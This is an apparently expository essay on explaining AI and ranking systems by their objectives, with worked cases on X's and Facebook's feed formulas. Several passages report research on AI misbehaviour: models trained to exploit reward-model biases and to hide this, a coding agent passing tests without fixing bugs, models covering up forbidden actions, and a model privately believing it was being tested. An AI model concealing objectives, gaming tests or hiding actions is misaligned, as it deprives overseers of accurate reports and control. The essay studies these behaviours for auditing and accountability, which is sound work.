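Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17.4 cm, and its towers average 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75. The formula resembles Młynarski and colleagues' measure of nearness to an optimum, but it compares the model with its own best instead of the best possible, so a model that measures badly under all conditions can still score 1.

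Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but then built a poor tower from the single readings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Adding "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

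The score applies only to the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have rewarded short answers or quick completion, so skipping measurements could serve another objective. Similarly, a score for getting the coin would not show that CoinRun's agent was running competently to the right. The method also assumes that a model identifies how the parts of a task fit together. The researchers read the logs and found that this was nearly always true.

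### A useless key

A model that uses all its abilities can still fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tried to detect such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The map showed the whole grid, so they could calculate the best moves exactly. The model always chose a best move on grids without obstacles, but only 67 percent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

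The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. To judge the 17 percent, we would also need to know how often the model crosses the same square when there is no key there.

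In another grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs, compared with about half for a model with no preference. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the cause differs from that in Langosco and colleagues' chest game, where the agent had needed keys to earn its reward.

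The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from a model's internal activity, to estimate what was in each square of the grid. It got about 70 percent of squares right and placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average. They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers concluded that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

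This is suggestive, but a wrong map can make a wrong move look correct by chance, because in open space any given direction leads toward about half of the places where the goal could be. Over all moves, the decoded map also predicted the model's choices slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5 percent versus 86.9 percent). The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but extra positions make any move more likely to count as right.

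The researchers also replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once. Replacing it in single layers, at the points where the probe had read the map, did not change the moves. The probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves.

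### Searching for a planted objective

When researchers try to identify an ordinary model's objective, they have no known answer to check their conclusion against. An auditing game provides one, because some researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and others try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

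Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of the reward models that score answers during training. One document might claim that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data all discovered its objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts and read its answers, did not.

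Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to examine its internals. It found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The data search and the internal tools were key to winning. Anthropic cautioned that it had also used this game while developing the agent, so the results may be unrepresentative.

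In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained the same objective into Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. To test whether it had learned a general objective or just a set of habits, they had it read about all the biases, then trained it to exploit all but five. After that training, it also exploited the other five more. This would be expected if the model had learned an objective such as "do whatever reward models prefer", but not if it had learned separate habits. The training carried over to the five biases better when it used pairs of better and worse answers than when the model imitated good answers.

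They also found an internal feature (a pattern of activity) that appeared when the model exploited several unrelated biases, for instance by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the documents about reward models. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers weren't sure it would have led an auditor to the objective.

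A single planted objective can't show which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

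| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of another AI auditor's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and changes to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper that wrote the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that wrote unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools here didn't look inside the model, which seems to conflict with the earlier game, but the two setups differed. The investigator in *AuditBench* had no tool for searching the training data, and one of its internal tools was a standard version, whereas Marks and colleagues had trained theirs on the invented documents. Internal tools did help somewhat with the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent.

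How the researchers had planted a behavior mattered even more. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time when a model had learned the behavior from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations were much harder to audit, and stronger training against confession removed most of the tool's advantage. This is a reason not to expect such high success rates with objectives that arise by accident, such as the CoinRun agent's objective of moving right, which it didn't learn from documents.

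Auditors who have an earlier version of the model can also compare it with the current one. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that extra training has made more probable. Applied to the model with the 52 planted biases, it found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the biases. "AI" also ranked near the top of the list, and all the biases relate to AI reward models. Such a list can show auditors where to look, but they still have to test the model's behavior, for example by asking it for recipes.

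### Checking a coding agent

Suppose a company trains a coding agent to fix bugs and rewards it whenever a program passes its tests. The agent sometimes makes the tests pass without fixing the bug. Its objective may be to pass the tests, or it may be trying to fix bugs and failing.

We can start by changing the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. We give the agent programs with an incorrect test, so that a correct fix will fail it, and run each case several times. If the agent consistently alters working code to satisfy the test, passing tests is the better description of its objective.

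The agent might not notice that a test is wrong. To separate its goal from its ability, we can show it the same tests with no bug to fix and ask which are incorrect. If it can't tell, the fact that it follows them is only weak evidence of what it pursues.

If it can tell, it may still overlook the problem during a larger job, just as the models in the tower task measured less carefully. A probe might show whether the agent's internal activity during the job differs between correct and incorrect tests. Because a probe can detect information that the agent doesn't use, we would then need to alter that activity and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

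The training history can show where the behavior came from. If passing the tests and fixing the bug always went together in training, the reward never favored one over the other. If the agent often earned a reward for satisfying an incorrect test, those rewards are a likely cause. We should also give the incorrect tests to the version of the model from before this training. If that version already alters working code to satisfy them, the behavior began before this training.

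Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't prove the agent has a particular objective, but the company can still act on the best-supported one. It could train the agent on some programs with incorrect tests as well, and reward only real fixes. It should then test the agent on a different kind of conflict, such as a program whose tests are all correct but don't cover the bug. An agent that has only learned to distrust suspicious tests will pass the tests and leave the bug in place.

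## Matching the explanation to its use

The company with the coding agent wanted to retrain it, so it needed to know what the agent pursued and where that behavior came from. People with other purposes need to know different things. Suppose a phone company scores contract applicants with a program whose objective is to identify people who will pay their bills. A manager may want to forecast the program's decisions, an engineer may have to repair it, a regulator may have to judge whether anyone should use it, and an applicant may want to contest a refusal. Knowing the objective helps some of them much more than others.

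### Forecasting

The manager gets the most from an explanation by objective. If the program is good at its job, she can forecast without knowing how it calculates a score that refusals will rise in a recession, when more applicants fall behind on their bills, but not which applicants it will refuse. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, gives a similar example from advertising. It is hard to tell why one person saw a particular ad at a particular time, but companies keep their ad systems running because the systems bring in clicks and profit.

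Knowing the objective also helps us decide where to look when a forecast fails. Dennett observed that we give up the assumption of rationality last. If a man does something odd, we first suppose that he didn't hear, didn't know, or cares more about something else than we thought. We stop predicting from his goals and look for patterns in his responses only in extreme cases. Similarly, if the program accepts someone with a long history of debt, the manager might guess that the program never received that history. She should then check, because such explanations are easy to invent.

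### Repairing a fault

Nobody can tell from the program's objective that a disk is about to fail. Dennett held that we can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance, and that we mostly keep this stance for breakdowns. The cause of a breakdown is often easy to find, as when the machine is unplugged or full of flood water, so a repair seldom requires a complete account of the mechanism. The engineer knows from the objective what counts as a failure and only has to find the part that is behaving abnormally.

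Many software faults occur while the hardware is working correctly. Suppose the program starts rejecting every applicant who has recently moved. The engineer reruns a rejected application, changing one entry at a time, and discovers that a new address form has shifted the columns, so the program is reading house numbers as unpaid bills. This test works only if she can reproduce the original decision. Kroll argues that engineers can build any computer system to allow this, even one that uses randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice.

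### How much of an AI model's mechanism researchers can explain

A neural network is harder to repair because nobody wrote the rules it follows. For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to recover such rules completely by breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team has shifted toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

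Repair is one reason for the shift. AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. The model's written reasoning may not show this. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

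Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description alone. They rewarded the pair when the reconstruction was close. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers backed up these findings with independent methods.

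The selecting objective here is accurate reconstruction, whereas the stated objective is a true explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description might include a false detail simply because it doesn't harm the reconstruction. Lindsey reports that such tools already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

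Other interpretability methods can also mislead. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of brain locations tested found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. If a test gives a false alarm one time in 1,000, applying it to 10,000 locations will produce about ten. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that many methods produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. An engineer could start by running the same tool on an untrained network to see whether it produces an equally convincing explanation.

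Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding the mechanism itself. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of the neuron responses examined have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata offers the argument as a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. But an engineer who knew each neuron's job would still have to work out which neurons combined to cause a particular failure.

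### Judging whether anyone should use the system

A regulator might refuse to approve the scoring program until someone can explain its mechanism. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords took roughly this position, calling it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless there is "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) objected that this is a double standard, because we never ask people to explain the mechanisms behind their decisions.

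A loan officer can give reasons for refusing a loan, but those reasons don't describe what happened in her brain and may not be her real ones. She may have been swayed by how much she liked the applicant at first. Judges must give reasons too, yet appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's impression of whether a witness was telling the truth. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, for both people and machines, the standard of explanation should depend on how much is at stake. They also warn that requiring explanations of mechanisms could force people to use simpler programs that make worse decisions.

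They want a machine to give something closer to the reasons a person would give, such as how heavily each factor counted. A car insurer could tell a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of his driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues class this as an explanation from the intentional stance. But the explanation is a short summary of how the program's inputs affect its output, and it doesn't mention the insurer's objective. The insurer has to consult the program to know whether the summary is true.

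In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for people and algorithms in two kinds of situation. A general argument for such a standard is that people take on duties when they give reasons. If a loan officer cites an unsteady income, her manager can ask why she approved the next applicant, whose income was just as unsteady, and can discipline her if she lied. A program that prints the same sentence takes on no such duty. Zerilli and colleagues reply that we need penalties because people, unlike machines, have motives to behave badly. Their reply addresses the worry about motives, but a program without motives can still print a false reason.

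When a person gives a reason, we also rely on shared assumptions, such as that the officer wasn't influenced by the spacing of the letters on the form. We can't assume this of a neural network, any more than KataGo's opponents could assume that it would handle rings of stones correctly. So I think a machine's stated reasons need more checking than a person's, even if they need no more detail.

Kroll agrees that a full account of the mechanism is often unnecessary, but places the duty to explain on the people who built and run the system. They chose it for a purpose and had some grounds for thinking it suitable, and a regulator can demand to know who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how they tested the result. Kroll adds that someone must measure what the system does in real use, since designers can't foresee everything.

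The objective matters a great deal in this kind of review. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Kroll would reject such a model because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and the model should be hard to manipulate. A regulator who knows the score's purpose can rule out clothing even when it predicts repayment well.

A system can also meet its objective and still do harm. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions. The news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. This can happen even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, police rearrest 60 percent of those with a high score and 20 percent of those with a low one:

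| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 50 | 25 |
| High score, no new arrest | 20 | 10 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 40 | 60 |
| Share with a high score among those with no new arrest | 33% | 14% |

The score predicts arrests equally well in both groups, yet harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high score. ProPublica could find a disparity like this by comparing scores with outcomes. Fully explaining the score's mechanism wouldn't settle whether the disparity is acceptable.

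However, design documents record only the stated objective. The designers of CoinRun could have written flawless documents about an agent that collects coins. For a trained model, the regulator should therefore give more weight to tests in the conditions where people will use it.

### Contesting one decision

None of this explains why the program refused a particular applicant, because its purpose is the same for everyone it accepts or refuses. Kroll doubts that a right to individual explanations is the remedy, because such explanations can be just-so stories and don't reveal unfairness to whole groups. But an applicant may have no other way to find a mistake in her own case, and EU law gives her a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her.

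The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor.

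The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), specifies that she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

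An objective alone would almost certainly fail this test. "The score estimates whether you will pay your bills" doesn't identify any of the data, so CK would have nothing to dispute. Suppose a program requires 60 points. It gives 40 for having no unpaid bills on record, 3 for each year at the current address up to a maximum of 30, and 20 for already being a customer. A customer with one unpaid bill and seven years at her address gets 0 + 21 + 20 = 41. The company could tell her that she would have scored 81 without the bill, but only 50 with the maximum for her address. She could then contest the bill if it belongs to a neighbor with the same name.

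This is a contrastive explanation, like those for chess moves, and it is far shorter than an account of the mechanism. The company can produce one even for a neural network that nobody understands by rerunning the network with different data, but it has to use the program that made the decision. The words "actually applied" exclude plausible reasons that played no part in the result, and Zerilli and colleagues say people often give such reasons. The ruling therefore requires less detail than a full account of the mechanism, but more accuracy than we can count on from a loan officer.

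Once the applicant knows which factors counted, the objective also becomes useful to her. If the program took points away for cheap clothes, she could argue that her clothes have nothing to do with whether she can pay €10 a month. If it favored customers likely to run up late fees, she could object to the objective itself.

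## A full worked case of feeds ranked for engagement

We can partly read the objective of a program that ranks a social media feed. X, formerly Twitter, has published its ranking formula, and a former employee leaked details of Facebook's. The mechanism is harder to follow because the formula depends on a neural network's predictions about each user. A feed is therefore a good example for working through the whole procedure, from choosing what to explain to finding where the explanation fails.

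We will ask why a ranked feed contains more of some kinds of posts than a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. We won't try to explain why one person saw a particular post, because the rankings are too inaccurate for us to predict single posts from the objective. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that on most platforms people respond to fewer than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them. The rankings are much more accurate in the aggregate.

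### From predictions to a score

A social media company may want advertising revenue, loyal users or a healthier public debate, but nobody has a good way to measure how a single post affects any of these. A program can, however, record within seconds whether a user clicked, liked, replied or kept watching. Narayanan explains that almost every large platform therefore ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them.

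A fast search first narrows the available posts to a manageable number. A model then estimates the probability of each kind of response, roughly from how similar users responded to similar posts, and the program combines the probabilities into a score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the chance that this user will like the post, and w₁ the weight that the company gives to a like.

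Twitter published its weights in the spring of 2023. Narayanan wrote in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* that no major platform had done this before. In the first version, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much. Twitter soon changed the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

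Suppose the program has to order two posts, a photo of a friend's dog and a stranger's complaint that dog owners are ruining the city's parks. It predicts a 10 percent chance that the user will like the photo and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply. For the complaint, both chances are 3 percent. If we ignore all other actions, the scores are

photo: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.12

complaint: 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.42

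The complaint goes first, although the user is more than three times as likely to like the photo.

X released new code for its feed in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X added details of its filters and ranking settings in August. The model is now a transformer based on Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

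*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives August weights of 0.5 for a like and about 5 for a reply. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the same code, counts about 60 predicted actions and describes adjustments that X makes to the formula. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author.

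| | Friend's dog photo | Stranger's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Revised 2023 weights | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| August 2026 weights | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| August 2026 weights with both adjustments | 0.15 | 0.12 |

With the adjustments, the photo comes first, even though the predictions about the user are the same in every row. We can work this out without knowing how the neural network produces its predictions.

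*A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the weights partly reflect what X values and partly compensate for how rare an action is. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, which is 40 times that of a like, and Hutchinson's article concludes that X is mainly trying to encourage sharing. But if a user has a 2 percent chance of liking a typical post and a 0.05 percent chance of copying its link, each action adds 0.01 to the score.

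Published weights also go out of date quickly. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in early December 2026 that the weight of a like was now 0.708. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026).

### What the formula predicts

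We can derive several predictions from the formula alone. People should engage more with a ranked feed than with a chronological one. Posts that provoke replies should rank higher, whether the replies are friendly or angry, because the formula gives both the same weight. If X changes the weight of replies, the mix of posts should change too. The formula doesn't favor the political left or right, so any slant must come from something else, such as who posts on X and what its users reply to.

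A rival description is that the program shows people what they want to see. The two descriptions lead to the same predictions for most posts, so we have to compare them on posts that people respond to but would rather not have seen.

In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, which supports the prediction about engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested which posts the ranking favors and whether users want them. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the top ten posts from each person's ranked feed, while the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random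 order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
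| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The ranked feed showed angrier and more hostile posts, as we would expect if angry posts attract replies. Users liked its selection very slightly better overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. So for political posts, "engagement" describes the feed's objective better than "what people want to see."

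Readers of the ranked feed reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry, because platforms test whether a new ranking brings users back, and pleasant feelings should do that. A vague objective such as "keep people coming back" can support a prediction of either pleasant or unpleasant posts. The published formula is a better basis for predictions because it specifies which actions count.

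The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only one moment. It also didn't test whether replies were the reason for the anger. A later study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* provides some evidence that they were. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American X users about their values in the fall of 2024 and collected their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the posts people replied to tended to conflict with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect on the feed. The study was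 observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch.

Changing the weights is a more direct test. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. In July 2026 X raised the weight of replies to friends' posts, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He described the change as a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which quadruples it.

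The formula predicts this result, since raising friends' posts pushes strangers' angry posts down. However, Bier gave no data, and something besides the weight may have changed. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported the same month that X had fixed a coding fault in its recommendations that may have filled feeds with accounts users didn't follow, and nobody could have deduced that fault from the objective.

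### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to test whether ranked feeds also change people's politics. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as we would expect if the ranked feed was optimized for engagement. But in 2023 the researchers reported no significant change in polarization or other key political attitudes.

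Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in its ranked feeds. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. As Milli and colleagues note, the experiment also couldn't measure how ranking changes what people post, because all participants' feeds drew on the same supply of posts.

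*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the ranking on as well as off. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study both changes.

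People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed engaged more and moved to the right on some current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their views on the war in Ukraine shifted too, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Their party identification did not change detectably.

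Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after the ranking was switched off. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so it still reflected the earlier ranking. This may help explain why the Meta experiment, which also only switched the ranking off, found nothing. For the same reason, the ranking also influenced the chronological feeds that Milli and colleagues used.

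The formula predicts the rise in engagement but not the move to the right. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets. Conservative posts may have attracted more replies, including from people who disagreed. Epstein and colleagues found more value mismatch among Democrats, and Epstein suggested that X might have more right-wing content or that Democrats might respond more often to posts they dislike. Alternatively, staff may have deliberately favored some accounts. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI doubts that publishing part of the code can settle such accusations. The same formula could produce a different slant on a platform with different users.

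A third approach is to reorder a feed without the company's help. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. People's feelings toward the opposing party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when the posts moved down, and about two points colder when they moved up. The effect is small, but the experiment shows that the position of such posts can change how people feel about the other party.

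### Whether YouTube leads its viewers or follows them

If many people watch extreme videos on a site that recommends them, the recommendations may have led viewers to the videos, or the viewers may have gone looking for them. YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time, and both explanations fit that objective. Telling them apart requires knowing which videos people would have watched without the recommendations.

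Annie Chen and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and published the results in 2023. A small group, most of whom already scored high on racial or gender resentment, accounted for most views of videos from extremist channels. They often reached the videos through subscriptions or links on other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who didn't already subscribe to them or similar ones. But YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study doesn't show how recommendations worked before then.

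Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the effect of users' choices from that of YouTube's recommendations. Each account first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat the two alike. It then followed YouTube's recommendations, and the researchers compared its viewing with what the person watched next. On average, the automated accounts watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan material, who were choosing more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have given them.

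This doesn't show that recommendations have no effect on anyone. An average can hide a few people whom the recommendations drew in, and a person's earlier viewing may have resulted from recommendations too. But the claim that YouTube maximizes watch time doesn't imply that it pushes viewers toward extremes. If someone will watch a cooking video for longer than an extreme one, the same objective favors the cooking video.

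### Where engagement stops explaining the feed

X's formula also includes actions that the company wants to prevent. A predicted report has a weight of −234. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that the user will report the complaint about dog owners, the post's score falls by 0.234, which is more than the 0.17 it gained from likes and replies in August. X then places it below every post with a positive score. A report is a recorded user action, just like a reply, so "the feed maximizes engagement" is false if it means that every action counts in a post's favor.

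Other rules adjust the summed score. If an author has several candidate posts, the second keeps only 62.5 percent of its score and the third about 44 percent. Such a rule may also serve engagement, since people may tire of one author, so an adjustment doesn't prove a separate aim. A filter for Brazil's 2026 elections is clearer evidence of one. X added it because of Brazilian electoral law, and we couldn't have predicted it from what users click on.

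Staff can also favor particular accounts. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warns that the number of readers need not rise by the same factor, because a higher position brings more responses, which then affect later rankings. That February, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had greatly boosted Musk's posts after one of them got fewer views than President Biden's. Musk denied that his posts had received abnormal promotion. Milli and colleagues were collecting feeds that month, so if the report is right, some of the posts they recorded appeared because of Musk's instructions rather than predicted engagement.

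Creators respond to the formula as well. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualized preview images became common. YouTube switched to watch time in response. On X, creators now read each release of the code for advice on how to reach more people. According to Mick, X has built labels for posts that fish for replies, and X says in its description of one label that predicted replies "are not counted" in ranking the post. Mick couldn't confirm that X had switched this on. If it has, two posts with the same predicted responses can get different scores. To predict the feed over several months, we have to predict what creators will do next and how the company will react.

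A larger problem is that people's clicks can conflict with their considered wishes. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modeled a user as having an impulsive side, which tends to keep scrolling, and a reflective side, which cares whether the time was well spent. Suppose someone spends 15 minutes on one feed and is glad she did, then spends an hour on another and regrets it. The second feed scores higher on minutes per visit, but after a few such evenings she may delete the app. A company that looks only at what happens during each visit can't distinguish enjoyment from a lack of self-control, though it can learn something from whether people return.

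Several studies have measured this conflict. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and ranking posts by those values produced an order uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts an ideal feed should put first.

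Ranking posts by what people ask for also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's posts by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. It had less hostility toward the participant's own side but about as much toward opponents. The pool of only about 20 posts per person may have contributed, since it probably held few civil posts from the other side.

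### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Its stated objective was to show people more from friends and family and less from businesses and news organizations. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 show that Facebook gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a simple reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. The selecting objective was therefore a weighted sum of predicted responses, as on Twitter. A long, bitter argument under a news story scored more points than dozens of likes on a photo of a new baby.

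Facebook did build part of its stated objective into the formula. Narayanan describes an adjustment for how close the user was to the person who posted. The adjustment would have been unnecessary if engagement had been the only aim, because the model could have learned from behavior how much each user cares about friends' posts. Narayanan interprets it as an attempt to avoid ranking purely for engagement, for the sake of long-term satisfaction. The gap between the two objectives is therefore not evidence that Facebook was insincere about the stated one.

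The points predicted what happened better than the announcement did. The Wall Street Journal reported that, in the leaked documents, Facebook's researchers warned of "unhealthy side effects" on political and news posts. One political party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. The party's account of its own motives is weak evidence by itself, but a strategist who knew only the points could have recommended the same shift.

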